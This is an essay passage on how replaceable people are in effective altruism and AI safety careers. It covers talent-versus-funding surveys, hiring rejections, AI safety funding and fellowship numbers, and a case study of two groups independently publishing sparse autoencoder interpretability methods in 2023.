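A charity that advises thousands of people can't work out who would replace each of them, but it can ask whether a field is short of suitable people. If it is, each suitable person is hard to replace. If the field is short of money instead, one more applicant adds little, but a donor who pays for another post creates a job for a good runner-up.

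In the podcast by Koehler and colleagues, Todd gave a test that compares working on a problem with earning to give and donating to it. If working does more good, the problem is talent-constrained, and if donating does more, it is funding-constrained. Koehler pointed out that this assumes you are equally good at both.

The answer can therefore differ between people. Suppose an extra analyst would be worth $80,000 a year to a charity on top of their salary. Someone who could otherwise donate $20,000 a year should take the job, while a trader who could donate $200,000 should keep trading.

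### Todd's case for talent gaps

In 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015), published four months after he apologised for oversimplifying replaceability, Todd argued that the movement's focus on moving money was one of its more serious mistakes. The movement had started with people asking how to spend money well, and GiveWell looked for, and so found, charities that could use more of it. Someone who had started by asking which jobs do the most good might have chosen different causes. For example, a diplomat might improve relations between America and China, which a philanthropist can't easily do with money.

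Todd called a cause short of a talent if adding a paid worker with that talent would create much more progress than adding money equal to the worker's salary. He said that GiveWell would recommend another charity if one met its criteria, which would give the charity access to tens of millions of dollars. Four professors of biomedical research had told 80,000 Hours how much annual funding they would trade for an especially good researcher. The lowest figure was about £100,000, and two were in the millions. The main exception was factory farming. Jon Bockman of Animal Charity Evaluators told Todd that vegan groups had many enthusiastic volunteers but not enough money to hire them.

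Todd said he had already allowed for replaceability in these examples, but he didn't show how. The professors' answers are also about an especially good researcher, so they are weak evidence of what an ordinary extra researcher would add.

Todd expected the shortage of people to grow, partly because Open Philanthropy was giving away only tens of millions of dollars a year and planned to give hundreds of millions. It eventually did, recommending $650 million in grants in 2024, according to one of its later job advertisements. He also expected donations from people earning to give to rise about tenfold in a couple of years, which looks too optimistic. When 80,000 Hours surveyed 22 such donors in 2017, they expected to increase their giving by 28% a year, which would multiply it by about 3.4 over five years.

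Todd suggested in a footnote that money might not solve the problem because donors can't easily tell from day to day whether research is any good, whereas they can pay for malaria nets and check the results. They therefore want researchers who share their aims, and extra money achieves much less once they have hired them all.

Many readers missed Todd's concession that anyone can help fill a funding gap, while only people with the right skills can fill a talent gap.

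### The leader surveys

80,000 Hours also tried to measure the shortage through surveys. *What skills are effective altruist organisations short of* (2017) surveyed 16 organisations in August 2016. *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community* (2017) surveyed 38 people, and *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018) surveyed 37. In the last two, 80,000 Hours asked leaders to think of a typical recent hire and say how much money would just make up for that person being unavailable, to them or anyone else, for three years. It also asked them to rate how constrained they were by talent and by funding, on a scale from 0 to 4.

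| | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Median sum for a senior hire | $1 million | $3 million |
| Median sum for a junior hire | $250,000 | $450,000 |
| Average talent constraint | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Average funding constraint | 1.1 | 1.5 |

If we take the 2018 junior figure literally, it comes to $150,000 a year. Few junior staff could have donated that much, so by Todd's test they were right to take the job.

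There are several reasons not to take the survey figures literally. A large sum can mean that the hire is very valuable, or that the organisation has so much money that another dollar does little. 80,000 Hours admitted that respondents hadn't considered what else donors could do with their money, which inflated the figures. Respondents also had little time, and some may have remembered the previous year's results. In 2017, many people gave the reciprocal of their intended answer to one of the harder questions. The 2018 answers for a senior hire ranged from $380,000 at the 10th percentile to $20 million at the 90th, so the apparent tripling of the median in a year may be mostly noise. 80,000 Hours advised readers not to change their minds much because of these numbers.

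The question is also poorly suited to assessing replaceability. It concerns people the organisation has already found, vetted and trained, and Moss and Sleegers note that the answers were not adjusted for how replaceable those people were. In their 2024 survey, hiring the first choice rather than the second was worth about a third as much as filling the post at all. If that was also true in 2018, and the $150,000 a year measured the loss from an empty post, only about $50,000 of it depended on having the first choice. Some people in software or finance could donate that much.

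A different question in the 2017 survey produced a much smaller contrast. 80,000 Hours asked how much more good an organisation would do over three years with twice the funding, and how much more with twice the pool of applicants. The 18 answers averaged 36% for funding and 48% for applicants. By these estimates both would help a lot, and the difference is hardly enough to decide anyone's choice of career.

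The survey results also depended on which organisations were included. 80,000 Hours mostly surveyed groups founded by people who identified strongly with effective altruism. It left out some charities that effective altruists donate to, such as the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets and can use a lot of money with few staff. A commenter on *Survey of leaders in the EA community* worried that the selection reflected social ties among leaders. The forum post *EA doesn't have a talent gap* argued that the gaps vary greatly by cause, and that earning to give is a very good choice for someone who thinks poverty matters most. Todd agreed about poverty, and in 2020 he recalled that GiveWell's top charities had recently expected a funding shortfall of about $100 million, even after Open Philanthropy's grants.

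### Why employers didn't just pay more

If good staff were worth so much, employers could have offered higher salaries. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Talent constraints vs funding constraints* cites Vipul Naik's suggestion that organisations that call themselves talent-constrained might be paying too little.

Todd argued in 80,000 Hours' *Think twice before talking about talent gaps* that higher pay may attract few of the people who care most about doing good, because they often care less about money. Employers may also have to raise everyone's pay to be fair. Suppose ten staff earn $60,000 each and the organisation raises all salaries by 10% to attract an eleventh. It pays the newcomer $66,000 and the other ten a total of $60,000 more, so the hire costs $126,000, about twice the old salary.

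But the raise is still cheap if the survey figures are right. It costs $66,000 a year more than hiring somebody at the old salary, and the median leader in 2018 valued a junior hire at $150,000 a year, presumably on top of the hire's pay. Employers who believed their own answers should have offered more, unless they thought higher pay wouldn't attract even one more suitable person. Salaries rose somewhat after Open Philanthropy's money arrived, and Todd thought this had helped a bit.

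### Twenty applications and no offer

In early 2019, a doctor writing under a pseudonym reported in *After one year of applying for EA jobs* that they had applied for 20 positions in a year and received no offers. The positions were mostly in work on the long-term future and on building the movement. The doctor had ranked 16th among about 6,000 German medical students and published eight peer-reviewed papers while studying.

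The list at the end of the post makes the story slightly less stark. The applicant withdrew from three of the processes, one employer decided not to hire, and another never replied. Several of the positions were at the same few organisations. But the applicant seems to have reached the last stage five times, with two days of trial work for one of those jobs. If each final round had three equally good candidates, a candidate would be rejected in all five about 13% of the time, so bad luck could explain the result.

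The 20 applications took seven to eight weeks of full-time work, and employers paid for some of that time in only four cases. The applicant felt they had been told that the movement badly needed people and then, after 20 applications, that this meant capable people. The applicant knew several others with similar records who had applied for at least five jobs each and got none.

The applicant happened to know these people, so the post can't show how common the experience was. In a comment, another person who had been looking for a job in 2018 reported spending about 100 hours on applications and receiving three offers, for a research programme at Oxford, a summer fellowship and a short research camp. The commenter had relied on savings of more than $10,000 and on parents who could have taken them in, and thought the movement was losing people who had neither.

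### A hundred strong applicants for five jobs

Open Philanthropy's 2018 hiring round was one of the applicant's 20 attempts. Muehlhauser wrote in March 2019 that more than a hundred applicants had very strong CVs and seemed to share the organisation's aims. The stages were a CV screen, three remote work tests, an interview and usually a three-month trial. Open Philanthropy hired four of the twelve people who did the trial, and a fifth person without a trial because their test results were so good.

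Todd thought the hiring round showed that Open Philanthropy had plenty of applicants with strong CVs but lacked people who could do excellent research immediately. It had the money to hire a sixth person, so he supposed it would have done so if anyone else had met its standard. Koehler added that hiring only five people suggested big differences between the candidates.

Muehlhauser's account suggests that the employer's limits mattered more. Much of the work was new to the organisation, which had no finished examples to show people and few training materials. It usually couldn't tell whether a person suited the job until about two months into the trial. He suspected several of the people it turned away could excel there in future. If he was right, the five who got jobs were less clearly ahead than Todd's reading implies. Muehlhauser expected that finishing the training materials could take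 years, and the organisation planned to try out far fewer people at a time.

Even so, Open Philanthropy gained from encouraging people to apply. Muehlhauser judged that three of the five hires might well not have applied without encouragement.

### How a shortage and mass rejection can both be true

Todd's *Think twice* article, which he wrote in 2018, corrects nine misconceptions about talent gaps. His corrections were roughly as follows:

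- Fields lack particular skills, not talent in general.
- Every shortage is a matter of degree, and extra money usually still helps.
- An organisation can be short of both skills and money, or of neither.
- Different causes have different shortages.
- Many of the vacancies that matter are in government, universities and companies.
- An organisation can value its last hire highly without making further hiring its priority, because recruiting is slow and risky.
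- A shortage doesn't make it easy to get a job.
- Higher salaries don't always end a shortage.
- Shortages can change quickly.

The seventh point is the most relevant to the rejected applicants. According to 80,000 Hours, a typical hiring process accepts between 1% and 10% of applicants. An employer three times as keen to hire as the average would accept between 3% and 30%, so most applicants would still be rejected. The required mix of skills must be uncommon, or the employer wouldn't be short of it.

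In 2018, the skills leaders most often said they wanted were operations (running an organisation's finances, hiring and administration), then management, then generalist research. Philosophers came last for the second year. Needs also changed fast. Organisations wanted web developers in 2016, but no leader listed them among the movement's needs in 2017.

A shortage of managers can produce both the high survey scores and the rejections. Suppose an organisation has 100 capable applicants for junior research jobs, but its managers have time to train only five people. Another capable applicant would change almost nothing, while another manager who could train five people would add five researchers. The organisation's leaders could truthfully say they lacked talent while turning away 95 capable people. The manager would be very hard to replace, but most of the researchers could easily be replaced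 from the rejected applicants.

Employers also have a reason to attract more applicants than they can hire. A comment on *Struggling to transition into an EA-aligned job* complains that organisations in the movement, believing the best candidate may be far better than the rest, encourage many talented people to apply and then reject them.

By a rough estimate, each application in a pool of 100 similar people is worth, on average, a hundredth of the gap in value between the employer's first and second choices. At the 2024 survey's median gap of $50,000 for a junior post, that is about $500 to the employer, or $33 an hour if each application takes 15 hours, the 2019 applicant's average. With 400 applicants, it is about $8 an hour. Both figures are lower if the employer can't reliably tell who is best. People who fail at the first stage spend much less than 15 hours, so a short application is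 more worthwhile than these figures suggest. *On failing to get EA jobs*, a 2024 account of repeated rejections, sensibly proposes that employers keep the first stage short and ask for more time only from those who pass.

### From money to managers

By 2020, Todd thought the movement had gone through three stages. In about 2012, it mainly needed money. The first salaries at 80,000 Hours were about £15,000 a year, so $100,000 could have paid four people. Around 2016, Open Philanthropy and other wealthy donors began to give on a large scale, and the movement needed talented people in general. By 2020, it needed people with particular skills, and organisations that could find, train and manage everyone else. A new graduate without special skills may have found it slightly harder to get a job in 2020 than in 2016.

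Todd thought the second stage happened because money and people are complements, so each is more useful when there is more of the other. The movement's money grew suddenly but its membership didn't, leaving more money than people could use well. This mismatch, which he called an overhang, raised the value of anyone who could put large sums to use, such as grantmakers, managers and founders of new organisations.

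He guessed that the number of people was growing by about 30% a year. That would nearly triple it in four years, so he thought it had partly caught up with the amount of money. But the movement had nothing like Teach For America, which takes in large numbers of graduates every year and trains them for useful work. Open Philanthropy would probably have seriously considered an excellent plan for spending $10 million, but few people could write and carry out such a plan.

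Todd also gave a reason why an extra person could be worth more than an extra $100,000 even if the movement had little money of its own. Someone who cares about a problem can get a salary from a government, a university or another foundation and work on it there. Koehler replied that a neglected problem has few such jobs, almost by definition. Todd thought the argument still held, since people could steer their research or their department's work towards the problem once they had a job. That takes independence, and he accepted that it is harder to do alone.

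He expected the bottleneck to move again. If the number of people kept growing and funding didn't keep up, the movement could go back to being short of money.

### The FTX collapse and the argument since

For a while, money grew faster. Sam Bankman-Fried, who had gone into finance to earn to give, made billions from FTX, his cryptocurrency exchange. By August 2021, 80,000 Hours had added a note to Todd's 2015 article pointing to a new analysis of how the balance between funding and people had changed. In 2022, Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund began making large grants, mostly for work on the long-term future.

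When FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, the movement lost one of its two largest donors. The fund's staff resigned, and many organisations lost grants they had been counting on. The movement's reliance on a few wealthy donors was a weakness in the argument for talent gaps, because Todd had treated growth in funding as more dependable than growth in people.

Later posts that link to the 2019 applicant's story give a rough idea of how the mood changed. A November 2021 post discussed whether it was still hard to get a job in the movement. An April 2022 post was a call for mid-career people to consider switching to such work. In April 2024, two posts within a week described how hard it was to get hired, and one also included praise for donating. The posts show what people were discussing but don't measure how many found work.

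The 2024 survey by Moss and Sleegers gives firmer evidence that money had become scarce again. They asked leaders how much more their organisation could spend in a year, if a large new funder appeared, before an extra dollar did less than half as much good as a dollar did at the time. The answers totalled $86.25 million, with a median of $5 million. That total is about 13% of what Open Philanthropy recommended in grants that year, though it covers only a handful of organisations that mostly support the movement itself. Respondents also rated outreach to very rich people as 7.5 times as valuable as outreach at the top 20 universities.

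Both results are probably biased towards money because of how the organisers chose the attendees. Moss and Sleegers didn't repeat the old scales for talent and funding, so we can't tell how much the balance had moved since 2018.

The same leaders still thought, on average, that the movement should give up about $2 million to gain one person with the lifetime potential of a typical junior hire, and over $7 million for a senior one. Moss and Sleegers suggest that a project with even a 10% chance of recruiting one such junior person a year might justify a budget of $200,000.

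That figure doesn't apply to everyone a recruitment project attracts. If employers are already turning away people good enough to hire, another qualified applicant may spend months applying without being hired. Recruiters would then do better to look for people with the skills that leaders rated highest. In 2024, those were still leadership and strategy, at 6.8 out of 7, while philosophical training scored 3.0.

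By 2025, when Ball asked on the EA Forum whether the movement was still talent-constrained, jobs with hundreds of applicants were common. In 2026, Todd still recommended earning to give to people it suits. The 2024 figures allow a rough comparison for someone offered a junior job. The typical employer would want $50,000 to accept its second choice instead, and a person who could donate $25,000 a year would give that much in two years. If they would have stayed in the job longer than that, they would probably do more good by donating, unless the runner-up would otherwise do valuable work elsewhere. Someone who could donate only $5,000 a year would need ten years, and should probably take the job.

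## What AI safety organisations have lacked since 2022

The leaders who estimated the monetary value of junior hires in 2024 mostly ran organisations that support effective altruism as a whole. AI safety has its own funders, employers and training programmes, and its funding and number of applicants have both grown greatly since FTX collapsed. How replaceable a newcomer is depends on whether the number of jobs has kept up with applicants.

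### How many people work on AI safety

In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), Stephen McAleese estimated how many full-time staff worked on safety at each organisation he could find. The totals were about 600 people in technical research and 500 in other work, such as policy and advocacy, up from his estimates of 300 and 100 for 2022. This implies growth of about 26% a year in technical research and 70% in other work, although some of the non-technical growth may come from a more thorough search. The trends he fitted to the years since 2010 were slower, at 21% and about 30% a year.

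McAleese counted people at organisations known for AI safety, not everyone who works on it. A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI objected that he had left out many academics and Chinese groups, and that the centre had about 18 technical staff, not 10. But at a Cambridge centre he put at 25 people, perhaps only a quarter of the staff worked on the relevant risks, and he listed Apart Research twice. He estimated that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had only 85 technical safety staff between them. Government bodies matter more than they did in 2022. The UK AI Security Institute, the European AI Office and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation account for 135 people, about an eighth of his total.

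No comparable count for 2026 seems to exist. If the field kept growing by 25% to 30% a year, it would have added about 300 jobs. Between 2,000 and 2,500 people were expected to finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026, in which newcomers do a project under a mentor, usually for a few months. That makes six to nine graduates for each new job.

This ratio is crude because some people do two fellowships, some are students who aren't looking for work yet, and others go to universities or companies that McAleese's count mostly misses. But even if there were really three times as many new jobs, there would be two or three graduates for each.

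### Money grew faster than staff

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, is the field's largest funder. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it reported committing $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million committed in August.

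Other funders grew too. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice as much as in 2024. Macroscopic Ventures planned to give $100 million in 2026, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to give $20 million to $40 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round was about $34 million, of which 86% went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*.

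The research nonprofit FAR.AI announced in 2026 that it had received commitments of more than $30 million during 2025 (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*). The forecasting organisation Epoch AI's *Support us* page lists $8.5 million from Coefficient Giving for April 2025 and $22.7 million for October 2026.

These totals are hard to compare. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* gives only $205 million for everything Coefficient Giving had put towards "navigating transformative AI" since January 2024, probably because Transformer counted published grants. A commitment can also cover several years of spending. Still, Coefficient Giving's commitments were set to grow about sixfold in two years, while the number of staff probably grew by about 60%, so the field as a whole was probably not short of money in 2026.

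People with good projects could still be short of money if the main funder avoids their kind of work. Coefficient Giving probably supplies well over half of the philanthropic money for AI safety, and it doesn't fund some whole categories of projects. Some smaller funds that might have filled the gap were in trouble. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, one was looking for new leadership in April 2026, and another, set up with $10 million in 2023, appeared to be winding down.

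AI safety also has few grantmakers, only 30 to 60 people worldwide. Asya Bergal, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, wrote in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) that her team of 11 gave away over $150 million in 2025, or about $14 million each. The team makes up a third of the funder's AI grantmaking staff, which implies about 33 people in all. If those 33 had to give away $1 billion, each would have to handle about $30 million. A colleague wrote that when the funder wasn't doing something people wished it would, the likely reason was that nobody had time to think about it.

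Donations from AI company staff could widen the gap between the money available and the people available to use it. One commenter on Bergal's article expected much more funding from Anthropic's employees very soon. In spring 2026, a prediction market gave an 84% chance that Anthropic would list on the stock market by the end of March 2027. A listing would make it easier for employees to sell shares and donate the proceeds.

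### Applicants for each place

MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which matches early-career researchers with experienced mentors, is probably the best-known fellowship. Transformer reported that applications had risen about twentyfold in three years and that MATS was almost as hard to get into as Harvard. yeedrag (2025), in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, put the acceptance rate at 5% to 8%, partly from hearsay, and spent 22 hours on an unsuccessful application. Pivotal, which runs a similar research fellowship, accepts about 3% of applicants and says comparable programmes accept 1% to 5%.

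The number of fellowship places has grown too. Pivotal had 15 places in 2024 and 38 in 2025. GovAI, a research centre for AI governance, had a record 74 full-time fellows in 2025 (*Annual Report 2025*). MATS moved to three cohorts a year in 2026, and OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot fellowship for outside researchers. Applicants still far outnumber places. If 2,000 fellows represent 5% of applications, the programmes receive 40,000 applications a year. Even if each applicant sends five, that would be 8,000 people, about seven times McAleese's count of the whole field.

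Acceptance rates overstate how hard it is to get into at least one programme. Someone with a 3% chance at each of ten programmes has a 26% chance of at least one offer if the decisions are independent. They probably aren't, since programmes look for similar things, so strong applicants should do better than 26% and weak ones worse.

A low acceptance rate is also weak evidence of whether one fellow displaces another. Many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for because they think too few applicants are good enough. Under this threshold hiring, fellows displace nobody, unlike those at a programme whose mentors can't take on anyone else.

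Reviewers with thousands of applications have little time for each, so the people they reject probably include many who are as good as those they accept. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) proposes that programmes at least send rejected applicants advice and point them to other opportunities. Some people also suggest letting applicants who narrowly miss one programme skip the first stage at another. Any such scheme would raise the value of what displaced applicants do next.

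### What hiring managers wanted in 2024

Fellowships are mostly a way into jobs, and MATS has twice asked employers what they were looking for. For *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), its staff held 31 interviews with senior researchers, leaders, funders and others. They sorted researchers into three types:

- Connectors come up with new research directions by linking theory to experiments.
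- Iterators run many experiments quickly and learn from the results.
- Amplifiers know enough about the research to be useful in it, but are at their best managing people and projects or communicating.

| Employer | Wanted most | Wanted next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at the leading AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine learning engineers |
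| Technical organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

Company safety teams had long lists of experiments and needed people with strong software skills to run them, since weaker programmers can struggle with a company's enormous codebase. Small organisations had usually formed around one Connector's idea and wanted people to test it, so a second Connector was of little use. Once an organisation approached 20 people, it needed someone to manage them.

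Few employers wanted Connectors, although most would have made an exception for someone with a strong record. Yet many aspiring Connectors were applying to MATS. One interviewee complained that the field already had plenty of "idea guys" whose ideas weren't very good. Funders of independent researchers saw no shortage of talented applicants, but wished more of them would work on existing research directions.

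Money was still a constraint in 2024, at least for the smallest organisations, which MATS described as generally short of funding. They probably needed a grant to hire an Iterator, so another donor would probably have helped them more than another applicant.

### The shortage of mentors

By late 2025, when John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS, employers were instead complaining that technical organisations had too few senior people to supervise the many talented junior researchers arriving. A senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors well, and extra money doesn't change that. So organisations hired only people who could work almost unsupervised from the start, which kept out the juniors who might have become supervisors.

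A rough model shows how slowly such a shortage eases. Suppose each senior researcher supervises four juniors, and after three years one in four of those juniors can supervise others. The number of supervisors then doubles every three years, which is growth of 26% a year. These inputs are illustrative, but McAleese's technical count grew at the same rate between 2022 and 2025. If money and applicants grow much faster than this, most of the extra applicants will have to wait.

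Some of the people Teichman interviewed pointed to limits other than mentorship. Some large organisations had room to grow but couldn't get approval for more posts. The leading AI companies mostly recruited the engineers who build safety measures into products from their existing staff, so outsiders found it hard to get these jobs even after a fellowship.

Employers relied most on having worked with a candidate or on praise from someone they trusted, which they found more informative than interviews or publications. An employer that considers only people it has heard of may find just one good candidate, even when several people without connections are equally good. If that candidate declines, the employer may leave the post empty. The candidate is then hard to replace, but only because the employer doesn't know about the others.

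Employers also expected AI to change which people they needed. Senior engineers got far more out of AI coding tools than junior ones, who often accepted bad code. Employers expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years. In 2024, Iterators had been the most wanted type and Connectors the least, but most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the experiments.

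Both studies summarise interviews and don't give numbers of vacancies or failed searches. MATS also has a reason to find a shortage, because it trains researchers and raises money by arguing that the field needs them. But Teichman's main finding was a shortage of people whom a ten-week programme can't produce, which doesn't favour MATS. That finding also fits the large number of fellows and the small number of jobs.

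### A pipeline built for researchers

In 2025, a young applicant who had spent six months failing to get into fellowships argued that the training system was part of the problem. Of more than 20 full-time programmes, the applicant found only three for people who didn't want to do research, and each accepted at most 2% of applicants. Yet leaders in the 2024 survey had rated leadership, policy expertise and media skills as the skills the movement needed most.

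The applicant argued that this distorts who ends up in the field. Someone who is better than 94% of people at research but narrowly misses a fellowship might be better than 99% of people at advocacy, yet never enters the field to find out. Newcomers also conclude that research is the normal way to help, so few think of writing to an employer about other kinds of work. And people who have done a research fellowship look more committed than outsiders when they later apply for other roles, such as management.

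The argument rested on about 30 hours of research and a small number of conversations, though the people consulted largely agreed. An experienced hiring manager disputed the third reason. This person would hire a researcher who had moved into management over a manager with a business degree, because a researcher can learn to manage people but a manager can't easily learn enough of the technical work to set priorities. The hiring manager had also employed several people with few ties to the movement. This is a good objection for research managers, but it doesn't apply to lobbyists, fundraisers or heads of operations.

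Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, came close to the applicant's view. He named finding more Amplifiers when the podcast Into AI Safety asked him for the easiest gains in building the field. MATS had reported in 2024 that such people were plentiful outside the field and that organisations often hired them with little background in AI safety. People who recruit for operations were later less optimistic. They said that finance and legal staff can come from anywhere, but that programme managers usually need to know the field, and that employers mostly have to choose between committed juniors and experienced people who aren't committed.

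Some experienced people want to join the field but get turned away. A commenter on *New talent is coming to AI safety* had heard from several people that the field saw them as "too rigid and rule-bound", and another blamed a lack of specialist recruiters. *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines* calls the routes into the field "leaky", with capable people dropping out between stages. These complaints are evidence that the field loses good people, but they come from the people concerned and those who know them, so they don't show how many of these people employers would have hired with better recruiting.

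By 2026 the programmes were starting to adapt. GovAI planned to open its training to careers other than research and policy, and MATS had added a track for people who want to build the field.

### Whether researchers should recruit instead

Bergal wants to move people out of research and policy jobs. She claims that many marginal hires at the larger AI safety organisations could found or help start organisations that recruit and train others, and would do more good that way. Her examples of such employers include METR, which tests advanced AI models, and Anthropic's safety teams.

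She argues that if you get an equally talented friend to spend a career on AI safety, you roughly double what you would have achieved yourself. To show that people's careers can be influenced, she cites a 2023 survey of 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Asked to list the four most important influences on their careers, 60% included a programme or organisation that her team funded, a quarter named a university group, and a fifth named 80,000 Hours.

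Bergal acknowledges that the survey may not be representative, because her team found some respondents through the organisations it funds, and that it mostly reflects 2020 to 2022. The survey also can't show what the respondents would otherwise have done. Julian Hazell, who worked with her at Coefficient Giving, credits a grant and a GovAI fellowship with starting his career, but says he would probably have entered AI governance anyway, just more slowly.

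The doubling argument also assumes that the friend isn't replaceable. If the counterfactual share is 20%, you would have to recruit five friends to add one whole career. Recruiting someone who can supervise others or run an organisation would add far more.

Replaceability supports the other half of her case, though. A marginal hire at a large, popular organisation is likely to have a strong runner-up, so the organisation loses little if the hire leaves to start a new one. It loses more if supervisors are so scarce that the post would stay empty. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the nonprofit Redwood Research, agreed that people who could found such an organisation should strongly consider it, but didn't know how many of these hires had the ability.

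A commenter on her article objected that perhaps half of the people who start on AI safety now will never catch up with AI systems at research. Another replied that most of the good people do in the field doesn't come from their research. Bergal answered worries about timing by saying that people often start doing useful work within a year. If employers are right that junior technical work will shrink, the first commenter's objection is strongest for programmes that train students to run experiments.

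### How replaceable each role was by 2026

Those who say the field lacks money, people or mentors may each be describing one of several linked shortages. Funders need grantmakers to spend their money, and the organisations they fund need supervisors before they can use more staff, which keeps applicants waiting. Extra money helps most with good projects outside the main funder's interests, and an extra junior helps most at an organisation where a supervisor has time to spare.

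| Role | Signs of scarcity or plenty | Likely replaceability in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Junior researcher on someone else's research programme | Most wanted in 2024, but by late 2025 there were many trained fellows and too few supervisors | High |
| Senior researcher who can supervise | The main bottleneck for technical teams in late 2025 | Low |
| Researcher with a new direction | Little wanted in 2024 without a record, though most technical employers later expected demand to rise | Low with a strong record, high without one |
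| Research or project manager | First priority in 2024 for organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Low |
| Engineer building safety measures into an AI company's products | Companies mostly fill these jobs from their own staff | Fairly high |
| Operations and programme staff | Hundreds of applicants, few of them both experienced and familiar with the field | High for juniors, low for senior staff |
| Policy staff | Few applicants understand how government works, but the evidence is thin | Lower with government experience |
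| Grantmaker | 30 to 60 people handle hundreds of millions of dollars | Low |

The ratings are judgements, because nobody has measured these shares directly. The formula for job offers shows how far apart they might be. Suppose a junior researcher would do 100 units of good in a post, and a runner-up who would otherwise certainly take it would do 85 there and 10 elsewhere. Taking the job adds 100 − (85 − 10) = 25 units. Suppose a supervisor would also do 100 units, but there is only a 30% chance that anyone else would fill the post, and that person would do 70 in it and 40 elsewhere. Taking the job then adds 100 − 0.3 × (70 − 40) = 91 units. Both figures are before subtracting the good that the researcher or supervisor could do in another job.

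Juniors eventually become supervisors, so hiring one now eases the later shortage of supervisors. But this makes a particular junior harder to replace only if they are more likely than the runner-up to become a supervisor.

The ratings may become outdated. Employers in 2024 disagreed about what they would need in future, and MATS hasn't formally checked how well its findings from that year held up. Someone who starts two years of training in 2026 will be competing for jobs in 2028. By then, a large increase in donations could have paid for many more organisations, or AI could be doing much of the work that junior researchers now train for.

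## How replaceable AI safety researchers were

AI safety fellowships probably reject many applicants as good as those they accept, so if one fellow had turned down a place, someone else would usually have taken it. But that person might have studied a different topic, and the first fellow's result might then have appeared later or not at all. A researcher's replaceability therefore depends on whether someone else would have filled the post, and on whether, and how much later, someone else would have found the result.

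Suppose a fellow publishes a method in March that a university group would otherwise have published in September, and that having the method does 10 units of good a month. The fellow's work is then worth 60 units. Given the same place, the runner-up would have brought a different result forward by four months, worth 40 units at the same rate. If the runner-up leaves the field, the fellow adds only 20 units, but if the runner-up does that other project elsewhere without displacing anyone, the fellow adds all 60.

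Hiring records show at most whether the employer had someone else to choose. When two groups publish the same result independently, the time between the publications suggests how much later the result would have appeared without the first group. Economists have used researchers' sudden deaths to study what happens to a field that loses one of its members, though they have mostly studied eminent researchers. Researchers' own accounts also cover ordinary careers, but they are the least reliable evidence.

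### Two groups, one method

The clearest recent case of near-simultaneous discovery in AI safety comes from interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. A language model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers called activations. Single neurons are hard to interpret because they often respond to several unrelated things. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues suggested that this happens because models store more features (such as "this is a legal term") than they have neurons, and represent each feature by a direction in the space of activations.

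Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, tried to recover those directions with a small extra network called a sparse autoencoder. It turns each activation x into a list of feature strengths c, and then tries to rebuild x from them:

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

rebuilt x = Mᵀc

loss = (squared error in the rebuilt x) + α × (sum of the feature strengths)

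ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The matrix M is a dictionary with one row per feature, and b is a list of offsets. Training adjusts M and b to make the loss small. The first part of the loss rewards accuracy, the second rewards using few features at a time, and α sets the balance between them.

The group tested the method on two small language models. They had GPT-4 describe what each feature responded to and then predict where it would be active in new text. Its predictions were more accurate for the autoencoder's features than for neurons or for directions found by older statistical methods, although the advantage almost vanished in the last layer. The group also edited features to change how a model completed sentences about who gave what to whom, and needed to edit fewer of them than with one of the older methods.

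That paper came out in September 2023. On 4 October, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, in which they used a sparse autoencoder to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer language model. The papers came out at most five weeks apart, which is too short for the second group to have started after reading the first group's paper.

If Cunningham's group had published nothing, the basic method would have become public at most five weeks later, when Anthropic's paper came out. Losing any one of the group's five authors would also have delayed the method's publication by at most five weeks, even if the loss had held the others up for a year. If Anthropic's team had published nothing, the method would already have been public, although fewer people might have taken it up.

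These estimates are for the method. The papers differed, so without the first group, anyone who needed the editing experiments or features from a model with more than one layer would have waited longer.

The two groups also had a common background. Cunningham's group built on a 2022 forum post by Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, and Sharkey co-authored the group's 2023 paper. If that post also influenced Anthropic's team, neither paper might have appeared in autumn 2023 without it. But Cunningham and colleagues describe their approach as similar to one that Yun and colleagues applied to language models in 2021, and the underlying mathematics dates from the 1990s. The post probably brought the method forward by a few months to a year, though this is a guess.

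The value of those weeks or months depends on how useful the method turned out to be. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, cites work that uses the method to make models forget knowledge and to strengthen their refusals, as well as work on its limits. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) cites several improved versions and a paper arguing that a related tool is better for interpretability.

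One case can't show how often researchers have a rival a few weeks behind. This one is well known partly because the coincidence was striking, and it happened in a fashionable area where many people were looking for the same thing.

### Learning from human feedback

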